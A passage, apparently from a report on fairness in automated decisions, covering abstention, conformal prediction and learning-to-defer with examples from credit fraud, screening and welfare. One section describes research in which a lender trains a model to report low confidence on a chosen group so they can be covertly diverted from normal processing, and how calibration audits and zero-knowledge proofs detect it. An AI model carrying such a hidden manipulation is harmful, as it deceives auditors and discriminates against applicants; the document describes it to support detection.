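| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

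Even on MultiNLI, the gap grew. When the system abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A fraud model that relies on short credit files fails in the same way on honest newcomers such as the refugee.

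To explain the results, Jones and colleagues looked at each prediction's margin. The margin equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. With a threshold of τ, the system abstains on every margin between −τ and τ, and the accuracy of what remains is:

accuracy = share above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

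The effect depends on where a group's margins are centred. The following figures assume that margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last row, most predictions are wrong, so more wrong predictions than right ones lie far from zero. Discarding the predictions near zero therefore leaves a larger share of wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions of this general kind, abstention raises accuracy if the model starts out at least 50% accurate and lowers it otherwise. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. A fraud model would rarely be only 40% accurate overall, but it could easily misclassify most people in a narrow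 group, such as honest people with short credit files.

For a fairer comparison, they also imagined a system that, at each threshold, kept the same numbers of right and wrong verdicts but picked them at random, without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group, so having fewer wrong verdicts overall does not fully explain the widening gap.

### What later tests found

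In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three newer models that classify pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest scores and aimed for 80% coverage, meaning that the model would classify 80% of pictures and abstain on the rest. On the Waterbirds dataset, coverage for the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. Using only the highest score cut this shortfall to 4 to 6 points, while overall error rose by about 2 points.

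That remedy failed on NICO++, a collection of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six settings, where it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the original confidence score would have been better. Noise makes coverage more equal because it weakens every link between confidence and anything else, including whether the verdict is right. Comparing a proposed remedy with added noise is a useful test, since a developer should not take credit for fairness that noise alone could produce.

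The warning doesn't apply everywhere. On NICO++, Sahoo and colleagues found no clear sign that the worst setting did worse than it would under group-blind abstention. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines software that predicts how pupils will do on maths questions. With a target of 80% coverage, the software abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category. Abstention rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Unequal abstention can therefore reflect real differences in difficulty, but a bank has to show this for its own cases.

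Small groups are at a disadvantage when confidence depends on the amount of data. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted people in Adult, a standard income dataset, into cells with identical recorded features. They found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A system that abstains whenever it has seen few similar cases will therefore abstain far more often on non-white people.

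One proposal is to abstain only when the evidence rules out both verdicts, for example when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome in question. When the data contain few identical people, the method relies on the broader groups to which they belong. This results in fewer abstentions for minorities, and the method was more accurate than the standard models on the cases where it gave a verdict. But it is risky for someone unlike the people in the training data. A refugee's broader group may be "people with six-month credit files", and the fraudsters in that group are why her fraud score is high.

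### Equal abstention and its price

If the problem comes from unequal accuracy, the most direct remedy is to train a better model. Jones and colleagues tried group DRO, which minimises the average error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error over everyone. With models trained this way, abstention improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, though small gaps remained on two. The method needs group labels and enough training examples from each group, so it can't help a population that is missing from the training data.

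A bank can also set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier example, it could lower the small group's threshold until coverage reached 93%. It would then give 165 more verdicts. If a quarter of these were wrong, which is the error rate for that group's doubtful cases, it would make about 41 more mistakes. Alternatively, it could raise the majority's threshold until coverage there fell to 60%, which would add 3,300 manual checks, costing £330,000. Neither change would bring the small group's error rate close to the majority's.

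Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, work out the best rule under constraints of this kind. The user chooses what share of cases the system should decide in each group, and the rule must give the same share of positive verdicts in every group. As in Chow's rule, the system abstains when the probability falls within a band, but the band's centre and width differ by group. In their tests, moderate abstention allowed the rule to equalise the verdicts without losing accuracy on the remaining cases.

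Schreuder and Chzhen's method can adjust an existing model using records of people whose true outcomes are unknown, which is an advantage for groups that nobody has investigated. These records are enough to control how often the system abstains, but the accuracy of its verdicts still depends on the original scores. They also warn users not to overlook the assumption that somebody will handle the cases on which the system abstains accurately and fairly. If that assumption fails, the disparity removed from the system's verdicts may reappear in the manual checks.

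### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's answers by having the model give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a fraud check, the set might contain "honest", "fraud" or both, and a bank can treat a set that contains both as an abstention.

To build the sets, the bank takes, say, 999 past cases with known outcomes that it did not use for training. For each case, it calculates the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 900th smallest error. If that is 0.70, the set for a new applicant includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the refugee's fraud score were 34%, her set would contain both answers, but at 93% it would contain only "fraud".

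The guarantee follows from how the cases rank. If the new case comes from the same population as the 999 old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a bad model produces more sets with both answers.

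But the guarantee is an average over everyone. The overall figure would still be 90% if the set contained the true answer for 92% of the majority and only 52% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Similarly, if only 1% of a population were fraudsters, a system that always answered "honest" would be right 99% of the time and catch none of them.

A bank can get a guarantee for each group by running the procedure separately on each one. This requires calibration data from that group, because the argument about ranks fails if the new person and the old cases come from different populations. For a 90% guarantee, the bank needs at least 9 cases from the group. With only 8, the procedure calls for the ninth case in the order, which doesn't exist, so every set must contain both answers and the system abstains on everyone in the group.

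Nine cases are mathematically enough, but the result is unreliable because there is about a 13% chance that the set will contain the true answer for fewer than 80% of the group's members. With 999 cases, that share will almost always be within about 2 percentage points of 90%.

The most useful guarantee for an innocent person would cover the honest members of her group. If their prediction sets include "honest" at least 99% of the time, at most 1% of them can get a set that contains only "fraud", which directly limits the false positive rate. This guarantee requires at least 99 members of the group whom the bank knows to be honest. They must be typical of the group's honest members, not just those whom an investigator happened to clear.

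### Fair guarantees and unfair results

A guarantee for each group can still produce unequal results when people use the prediction sets, which are lists of likely answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to guess occupations from photographs or short biographies, or to identify the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants had no help, while others saw prediction sets with either an overall guarantee or one for each group.

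Guaranteeing each group the same 90% made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For the photographs, lists with an overall guarantee raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% when the person pictured was young and by 8% when the person was older. With a guarantee for each age group, the odds rose by 37% for young people and fell by 9% for older people, though that fall could be due to chance. To reach 90% for a group it finds difficult, a model has to give longer lists, which are less useful. The difference in average length between age groups grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

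Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set sizes. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of the human participants. They found the same pattern, though the difference was slight for the biographies. More equal set sizes were associated with more equal benefits across four datasets. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) seeks a compromise that reduces such disparities while keeping a guarantee for each group.

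These tasks had 8 to 20 possible answers, while a fraud check has only two, so its sets almost always contain one answer or both. Equalising the size of those sets is therefore much the same as equalising abstention, and has the drawback described above. Still, the experiments show that a bank can't judge fairness from the guarantee alone and has to look at what its staff decide.

### Hiding a doubtful prediction or showing it with a warning

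When a system abstains, the official usually doesn't see its prediction. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective abstention and compare it with selective friction, in which the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning that it is uncertain.

Their main objection to abstention is that it creates two tracks. Suppose two loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but the lender has less data on the second applicant's ethnic group. The first gets a quick and fairly consistent decision with the model's help. The second waits for a manual review, and the result depends more on which loan officer she gets. The officer also doesn't get whatever information the uncertain prediction contained.

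The objection that abstaining sends people to manual review is a good one if that review is worse for them, but it may not be. A loan officer who asks a refugee for her arrival papers has information the model lacks, and the refugee would be worse off with a fast decision based on a confident but wrong score. Sargeant and colleagues accept a version of this point for criminal sentencing, where they treat a judge's unaided decision as the normal standard against which any use of software must be justified.

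They think neither method is likely to count as direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because uncertainty is too loosely connected with race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An uncertainty threshold is a neutral rule, and slower, less consistent treatment can be a particular disadvantage. A lender could argue that it wants to avoid mistakes, but it would have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model, use different thresholds or show the prediction with a warning.

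Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally preferable, since everyone goes through the same process and the official loses no information. It could still be unlawful if the warnings led officials to refuse more people from protected groups. Public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal found a breach without requiring proof that the software was biased, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was.

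Friction has a legal advantage, but Sargeant and colleagues say it is uncertain whether it leads to better decisions. They worry most about cases where the model favours the applicant but is unsure, and the official takes the warning as a reason to refuse. They also note a perverse incentive. If an official sees every prediction, UK law may treat the decision as having "meaningful human involvement", which removes some of the safeguards for automated decisions even if the official approves everything without thinking.

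One experiment supports hiding an AI model's prediction when the model abstains. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using pictures on which a model had abstained. People did best when they knew that the model had abstained but did not see its prediction. But the researchers chose the pictures so that the model was wrong on about half of them. Predictions that were right 80% of the time might have helped.

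An official may also treat "no verdict" as information. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. In the cases where the AI model tended to be wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the model's wrong predictions reduced this to 50%. Accuracy partly recovered when the message "the model defers to you" replaced those predictions, but clinicians then left significantly more patients without treatment they needed than when working alone.

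They did so even though everyone had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was healthy. If border guards made the same mistake, they would let too many people through when the system abstained. But they might also make the opposite mistake and treat "unable to assess" as a sign that the traveller has something to hide. An agency would have to test its wording on its own staff.

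### Manufactured uncertainty

A bank could use abstention as an excuse to avoid certain customers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow and demanding that they give up. The lender's records show few refusals, so a regulator has little reason to suspect discrimination. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention".

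The researchers built such a model to show that this is possible. During training, they rewarded it for being accurate on most people, but for being right with low confidence on a chosen group. In the credit data, the group was applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. With two possible answers, the researchers' setting made the target confidence for this group 60%. The model was still right about 94% of these applicants, as before, so an audit of its accuracy would have found nothing. But a lender that abstained when confidence was below 70% could have turned almost all of them away from the normal process.

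The trick can be detected because a model that reports 60% confidence should not be right 94% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues propose auditing the model's calibration. In the credit test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was 11 points at the confidence level the lender had targeted. The lender could still cheat by showing the auditor a different model. To prevent this, the researchers use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the results come from its real model without revealing how the model works. For the credit model, the proof took less than half a second per test case.

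Poor calibration can also be an honest mistake, so a bad result calls for an investigation but doesn't prove intent. A more serious limit is that the auditor's test data must include the targeted people. The manipulation became harder to detect as the researchers removed those people from the test data. The auditor may have no such data for an unrepresented group, and a lender may not need to manipulate anything, because its model really is uncertain about that group. Comparing confidence with accuracy won't expose a lender that lets those applications sit in a queue. The auditor would have to check how long the applicants waited and how many eventually got a loan.

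### What happens after no verdict

Chow's rule treats abstention as a third choice with its own penalty. In security screening, however, staff must still let through, delay or search a traveller who gets no verdict. If 10,000 travellers get no verdict and 1 in 10,000 is a threat, letting them all through means missing one threat on average. Searching them all would find that person if the searches worked perfectly, but staff would also search 9,999 innocent people. Making them all wait three hours would take about 30,000 hours of their time, and many would miss their flights.

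Letting people through by default places the risk on the public. It also gives attackers a reason to look unfamiliar, as exempting a whole group does. DUO used a default like this for students it could not score. That may be sensible for student grants, where a mistake costs money, but it is much harder to defend where a mistake could kill people.

Searching or refusing people by default burdens those the system has the least data on. How well waiting works as a compromise depends on the deadline. A refugee can probably live with a week's delay to a credit card, but for a traveller whose plane leaves in an hour, even a short wait amounts to a refusal.

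Abstaining is a real alternative to a verdict only if someone learns something new about the person before deciding. If a bank refuses every applicant on whom its model abstains, this harms an honest applicant as much as a verdict of "fraud" would. Approving them all has the same effect as judging them all honest.

An agency can lower its false positive rate without searching fewer innocent people. In the first example of a screening system, the agency falsely flagged 9,999 of 999,900 innocent people. If it relabeled 5,000 of those flags as abstentions but still searched the same people, its false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%. To prevent this, the agency should also publish how many people it searched, delayed or refused without a flag.

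## Deferring to human reviewers, and how reliable their review is

When a system gives no verdict, an agency usually asks a staff member to decide. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to this step, so a system following it hands over every case the model is unsure about, whoever will review it. But a reviewer may do better than the model on some cases and worse on others. Deferral means passing a case to a particular person, and developers can train a system to defer only when that person is likely to do better than the model.

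### How learning to defer works

In learning to defer, developers train a classifier together with a rejector. The classifier gives an answer, such as "fraud" or "honest". The rejector decides for each case whether to use that answer or ask the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as:

*L* = average of ( 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} )

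Here *x* is the person's record, *y* is the correct answer, *h*(*x*) is the classifier's answer and *m* is the reviewer's. The rejector's output *r*(*x*) is 1 if it defers to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. *L* is the share of final decisions that are wrong, whether the classifier or the reviewer made them. The best rejector defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about such a record.

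*L* is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother quantity that treats "defer" as one more answer. Training raises the probability of the true answer and, if the reviewer got the case right, the probability of "defer". Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain record are honest, and the reviewer judges 80% of these applicants correctly. After ideal training, the model gives 33% to "honest", 22% to "fraud" and 44% to "defer", so it defers.

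The right choice for a small group depends on whether the reviewers know that group, as these invented figures show.

| | Majority | Small group, reviewers know it | Small group, reviewers don't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewers right | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Better decision-maker | Model | Reviewers | Model |
| Errors per 1,000 cases | 60 | 150 | 300 |

A system that abstained whenever it was less than 80% sure would send the small group's cases to the reviewers whether or not they knew the group. Reviewers who didn't know the group would make 400 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with the model's 300. Learning to defer would choose the model in that situation, but 300 errors is still far too many. The method only picks the better of the available decision-makers, so the agency needs to find another reviewer or more evidence.

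Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed the method partly to improve fairness. They argue that if a model is unsure about a group but the reviewer is biased against that group, the model may still be the better choice. They tested this on records of criminal defendants, using a second neural network as the reviewer. In one test, they reversed 30% of the reviewer's answers about younger defendants to make it unreliable, and the system learned to defer less often on them and more often on older ones. The best combination was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone, even though this reviewer was less accurate overall than the model.

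However, the simulated reviewer had an unrealistic advantage because it was given data on which defendants had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of what the system had to predict. The experiment shows that a system can adapt to a reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, but a real judge may have no comparable strength.

The remedy is also uncomfortable because staff prejudice against a group makes its members less likely to get a human decision. Deferring less often on that group may well reduce errors, but the agency should also retrain or replace those staff.

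### Deferral outside the training data

The rejector learns from past cases for which the agency has a record, a reviewer's decision and the correct answer. For an unrepresented group it has few such cases or none, so it has little basis for estimating how accurate the classifier and the reviewer will be. If reviewers were right in 90% of past cases involving applicants with short credit files, the system would refuse the honest refugee with a fraud score of 93% without sending her case to a reviewer. A reviewer who asked for her arrival papers might have cleared her in a few minutes.

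A few cases from the group don't help much. Suppose a bank has 2,000 reviewed cases, 20 of them from the refugee's community, and its reviewer got 16 of the 20 right. The reviewer's true accuracy for that community could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the bank can't tell whether she is better than a model that is right 70% of the time.

Often the recorded outcome depends on the reviewer's own decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) lists independent outcomes among the requirements of learning to defer that agencies often can't meet. If a welfare office records a claimant as a fraudster because a caseworker decided he was, the caseworker will appear to be right every time. A model trained on those records to choose which cases to send to her would treat her decisions as always correct, even about groups she regularly misjudges.

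*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a way to assign cases to reviewers using less data. The system uses conformal prediction to list the plausible answers for a case. If there is more than one, it picks the reviewer who has been best at telling those answers apart. On pictures of skin lesions, it needed 840 labelled cases per reviewer, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods. But a fraud check has only two answers, so the reviewer with the highest overall accuracy would get every uncertain case, including those from communities that a colleague knows better. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

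Another option is to skip the rejector and defer whenever an uncertainty measure is high. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty measures on about 101,000 photographs of eyes. About 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A good method should send human reviewers the photographs that the model would get wrong, which raises the model's accuracy on the rest.

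On ordinary test pictures, both learned methods worked at low deferral rates, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of cases, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred pictures of diseased eyes, whether or not the model could classify them. Several uncertainty measures worked as intended, including SWAG, which estimates uncertainty from how the network's weights varied during training. But with MC dropout, a popular measure that switches off random parts of the network and compares the answers, accuracy fell as more cases were deferred.

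The researchers then added blur or noise to the pictures to take them outside the training distribution. Blur made little difference. With noise, the learned method that had found the shortcut consistently deferred pictures that the model had classified correctly. Only SWAG and one other measure still worked, and the other measure's values were so small that setting a threshold would be hard.

This is a reason to be wary of learned deferral on unfamiliar cases, but we can infer little from it about people under suspicion. Noise makes a picture harder to read, whereas a newcomer's bank record can be clear and still mean something different from a long-settled resident's. Real pictures from a different camera were probably a closer comparison, but every model classified them so badly that the researchers didn't test deferral on them. The learned methods also used a fixed penalty for deferring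 instead of any doctor's actual decisions, so we can't tell from the study whether doctors would have done better on the deferred pictures.

Uncertainty measures aren't a safe default either. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, note that simple rules based on a model's scores can fail when the data shift or the reviewers are specialists. If staff know that a community arrived after the bank collected its data, they can write a rule that sends its members' cases to a suitable reviewer. The software then doesn't have to detect anything unusual about those cases, but someone has to keep the rule up to date.

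### Queues full of similar cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the test images, it would have made up 12% to 16% of the deferred images, about four or five times its share of all test images.

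In other datasets, the researchers made one class rarer in training. For two of the methods, that class's share of the deferred galaxy images rose from about half to about 90%.

They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy pictures each into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group got an even mix, while the others got 90% of one kind. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the even mix, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones, although the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant.

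Pesenti and colleagues suggest that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves, much as a student who has chosen "B" five times in a row may start looking for a "C". After longer runs, participants with uneven queues were more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. In visual searches, by contrast, researchers have found that people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues cite a study in which trained airport screeners also tended to miss them.

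Either mistake could matter in security screening. In the first example screening system, only 1 flag in 112 was right. A reviewer who checked 100 flags would have a 41% chance of seeing no real threat. She might then clear the next real one out of habit, or decide that somebody in the queue must be guilty and pick an innocent person. The galaxy study supports the second possibility, but its participants were online volunteers who may have expected an even mix. An experienced officer presumably knows that most flags are false. Telling new reviewers this would take little effort, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest it as a remedy, though they didn't test it.

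These results concern classes of images, so applying them to groups of people is an inference. "Smooth" was an answer to the question participants were asked, whereas a group of refugees includes both honest and dishonest people. A small group will still probably take up more than its share of a queue. In the earlier example of a bank that abstained on doubtful cases, the small group made up 5% of applicants but 200 of the 700 cases without a verdict. A reviewer who sees so many refugees in the queue might start to think of refugees as suspicious, when they are there only because the model's training data included few people like them.

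### What officials do with a flag

Officials who review flags correct some mistakes. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of live facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. They were able to analyse 42 of the software's matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known mistakes, or slightly more than half.

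In other settings, staff hardly ever change the software's result. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but according to figures published by Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

A low overturn rate can mean that staff approve everything without thinking or that the software is nearly always right. A high rate doesn't prove that they review carefully. German reviewers discarded 59% of automated airline passenger matches. At that rate, the reviewers in the first screening example would still pass on about 4,100 of the 10,089 people flagged, at most 90 of them real threats. To judge a reviewer, an agency needs to know how many innocent people she cleared and how many real cases she missed.

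Reviewers may also agree with a flag more readily when it fits a stereotype. In a Dutch experiment with 904 people, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, participants were more likely to follow advice about a person if it matched stereotypes about that person's group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the child-benefits scandal, which had just become a national issue, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the pattern may still appear among officials once the scandal fades, or in countries that have had no such scandal.

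Their experiments also showed no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. That doesn't rule out over-reliance, since people can trust both too much. For instance, the US clinicians in the earlier experiment on abstention did worse when they saw a model's wrong predictions than when they worked alone.

The best field evidence that review helps comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had talked to the caller and could look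 up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. But a correctly calculated score that misjudges an unfamiliar family may be much harder to spot, because nothing in the records contradicts it.

Some reviewers have too little time to catch mistakes. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software identified the claims as not meeting Cigna's rules. Cigna disputed this account of the process. Proper review takes many more people. The German passenger unit had about 677 automated cases a day in 2025, so giving each one ten minutes would take 14 people working eight hours every day of the year.

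### Reviewers of differing skill

Because staff time is limited, an agency has to decide which cases to send to which reviewer. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for studying this. It contains applications to open a bank account, generated from a real bank's anonymised records, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, some are biased against older customers, and others rely on only a few features. The analysts can handle only a limited number of cases in each batch.

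The model alone catches about 58% of frauds while wrongly refusing 5% of honest applicants. In the combined system, the bank automatically refuses the 5% of applicants with the highest scores. It randomly distributes the next most suspicious applicants among analysts until the analysts reach capacity, and accepts everyone else. The loss counts a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly refused customer as about 1/19. The last column below shows the false positive rate for the worse-treated age group divided by the rate for the better-treated one.

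| Who decides | Loss | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 3.0 times |
| Mixed team of analysts | 746–768 | about 3.4 times |
| Only analysts who follow the score | 813–816 | about 2.6 times |
| Only analysts biased against older customers | 712–736 | 4.3–5.3 times |

The analysts reduced the loss by about a sixth, though those who relied heavily on the score reduced it less. But the mixed team slightly widened the gap between age groups, and the team with the lowest loss treated older customers worst. A manager who looked only at losses would choose that team. The analysts are simulated, so these figures don't measure how biased real analysts are, but they show that review can save a bank money while making its decisions less fair.

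Letting analysts review up to 50% of applications instead of 20% changed the loss by only a few points, presumably because the additional cases were not very suspicious. For an honest newcomer, the automatic refusals matter more than review capacity, because if her score is among the highest 5%, no analyst will see her application, however many analysts the bank hires.

Alves and colleagues also trained a second model to predict each analyst's mistakes and choose the best analyst for each case. With the mixed team, this method gave a loss of 765 to 790, worse than choosing analysts at random. It worked better with some of the teams whose mistakes followed a simpler pattern. The researchers suspect the model had too few examples of fraud to learn from. Only 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*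 (2024), which uses the same data.

Finding the analyst who best understands a small community would be harder still. Suppose 50 analysts review 10,000 applications and 1% come from that community. Each analyst will see about two of its members, and most will never see a fraudster from it. The bank can't identify the right analyst from these records, but it could ask its staff who speaks the community's language or has handled the country's documents.

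### Reviewers who get tired

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read breast scans. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% by late morning, so their false positive rate rose from 17% to 28%. If fraud reviewers' accuracy fell in the same way, an honest applicant's chance of being wrongly refused could be more than 50% higher in the late morning than in the early morning.

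Mou and colleagues had the rejector use the time and the reviewer's recent record. They tested this mainly on simulated reviewers, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled everyday pictures. For three such reviewers, the combined accuracy of system and reviewer was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. Replaying the real people's answers gave similar gains, though one person's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

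Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of good and bad hours. Feedback on recent mistakes mattered more when a reviewer departed from that pattern. But the system learns whether a reviewer was right only on the cases it defers to her, so if it stops deferring because she is tired, it can't tell when she has recovered. This is another example of the selective labels problem. In fraud review, it may also take months to find out whether an applicant was honest.

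Mou and colleagues warn that agencies could use such records to monitor their workers, and that taking cases away from tired reviewers reduces human oversight. It could also make decisions less accurate for a person outside the training data, because a tired reviewer who understands her documents may still be more accurate than a model trained on no one like her. If the decision can wait, the agency could let the reviewer look at the case the next morning.

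### What makes a review informative

Review helps most when the reviewer has information the model lacked. In the first screening example, 90 of the 10,089 flags are right. A reviewer who looks at the same features and follows the score will confirm nearly everyone, so about 1 confirmed flag in 112 will be right. Suppose another reviewer calls each person's employer, and as a result confirms 90% of the real threats but only 9% of the innocent people. She will confirm 81 threats and about 900 innocent people, so about 1 confirmed flag in 12 will be right. That is a great improvement, but still far too uncertain to justify arresting anyone.

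How much a human reviewer improves on a model's decisions depends on whether she makes different mistakes from the model. In the Detroit watch theft case, the photo line-up added little because it relied on the same resemblance as the facial recognition match.

The value of extra information also depends on who gets it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer so that the system jointly chooses a reviewer and what extra information to give them, taking account of the cost of each. Suppose a credit specialist judges 80% of refugees correctly from their bank records, and 82% if she also sees their arrival papers. A colleague who knows those papers well judges 75% correctly without them and 95% with them. A bank that compares the two on bank records alone will choose the specialist, but it would make fewer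 mistakes if it got the papers and gave them to her colleague.

Knowledge of the group helps a reviewer recognize which facts are unusual. Someone who knows how refugees are housed won't be surprised by six addresses in two years, and will ask about something else. Such a reviewer can still have her own prejudices, especially if she belongs to a rival community, so the agency should check her decisions as it would anyone else's.

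A human reviewer needs enough time to obtain information about the applicant and understand it. In ten minutes she can read a file, but she probably can't reach a former landlord abroad. If she has to decide anyway, she will tend to rely on the AI system's score, and the review will have delayed the applicant without giving the bank any new information.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to overrule the software. Checking a birth certificate achieves nothing if officers treat a face match as "definitive", as US immigration officials reportedly said they did. Formal authority to overrule a match may not be enough, because officers also have to think about their careers. An officer could lose hers for releasing a traveller who later commits an attack, but may never hear about it if she wrongly detains a hundred others, so she has good reason to confirm a flag even when she doubts it.

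## Deciding what may follow a flag: clear, review, gather evidence or block

Even after a careful reviewer has confirmed a flag, the bank or agency still has to choose what to do about the person. The options differ greatly in what they cost someone innocent. For the refugee who applied for a credit card, they might be:

| Response | What an honest applicant loses | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
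| Check records the bank can already see | Some privacy | Mostly |
| Approve with a low credit limit | Part of the credit she wanted | Yes |
| Ask for one document | An hour or two | Mostly |
| Hold the application for an interview | A week or more, perhaps a day's pay | Partly |
| Refuse | The card | Only if she applies again |
| Report her to the police | Possibly her liberty | Hardly |

Evidence that justifies asking for a document may be far too weak to justify calling the police, so each response needs its own threshold.

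### Two thresholds from three costs

Chow's rule gives the thresholds if we treat review as abstention. Suppose clearing a fraudster costs £500, blocking an honest applicant costs £50 and reviewing anyone costs £5, counting the applicant's losses as well as the bank's. The bank should clear anyone whose probability of fraud, *p*, is below 5/500, or 1%. It should block anyone for whom *p* is above 1 − 5/50, or 90%, and review everyone in between.

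The middle band depends heavily on what a review costs. At £30 it shrinks to 6% to 40%, and above about £45 it disappears. An agency can't set sensible thresholds for either glancing at a file or stopping someone's income if it calls both a "review".

The bank may also be unsure of *p*. For a single decision with these costs, only the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities, matters. If thousands of similar cases show a fraud rate of 0.5%, the bank should clear the applicant. For a newcomer, it might think there is an 80% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The weighted average is then 1.08%, so the bank should review her.

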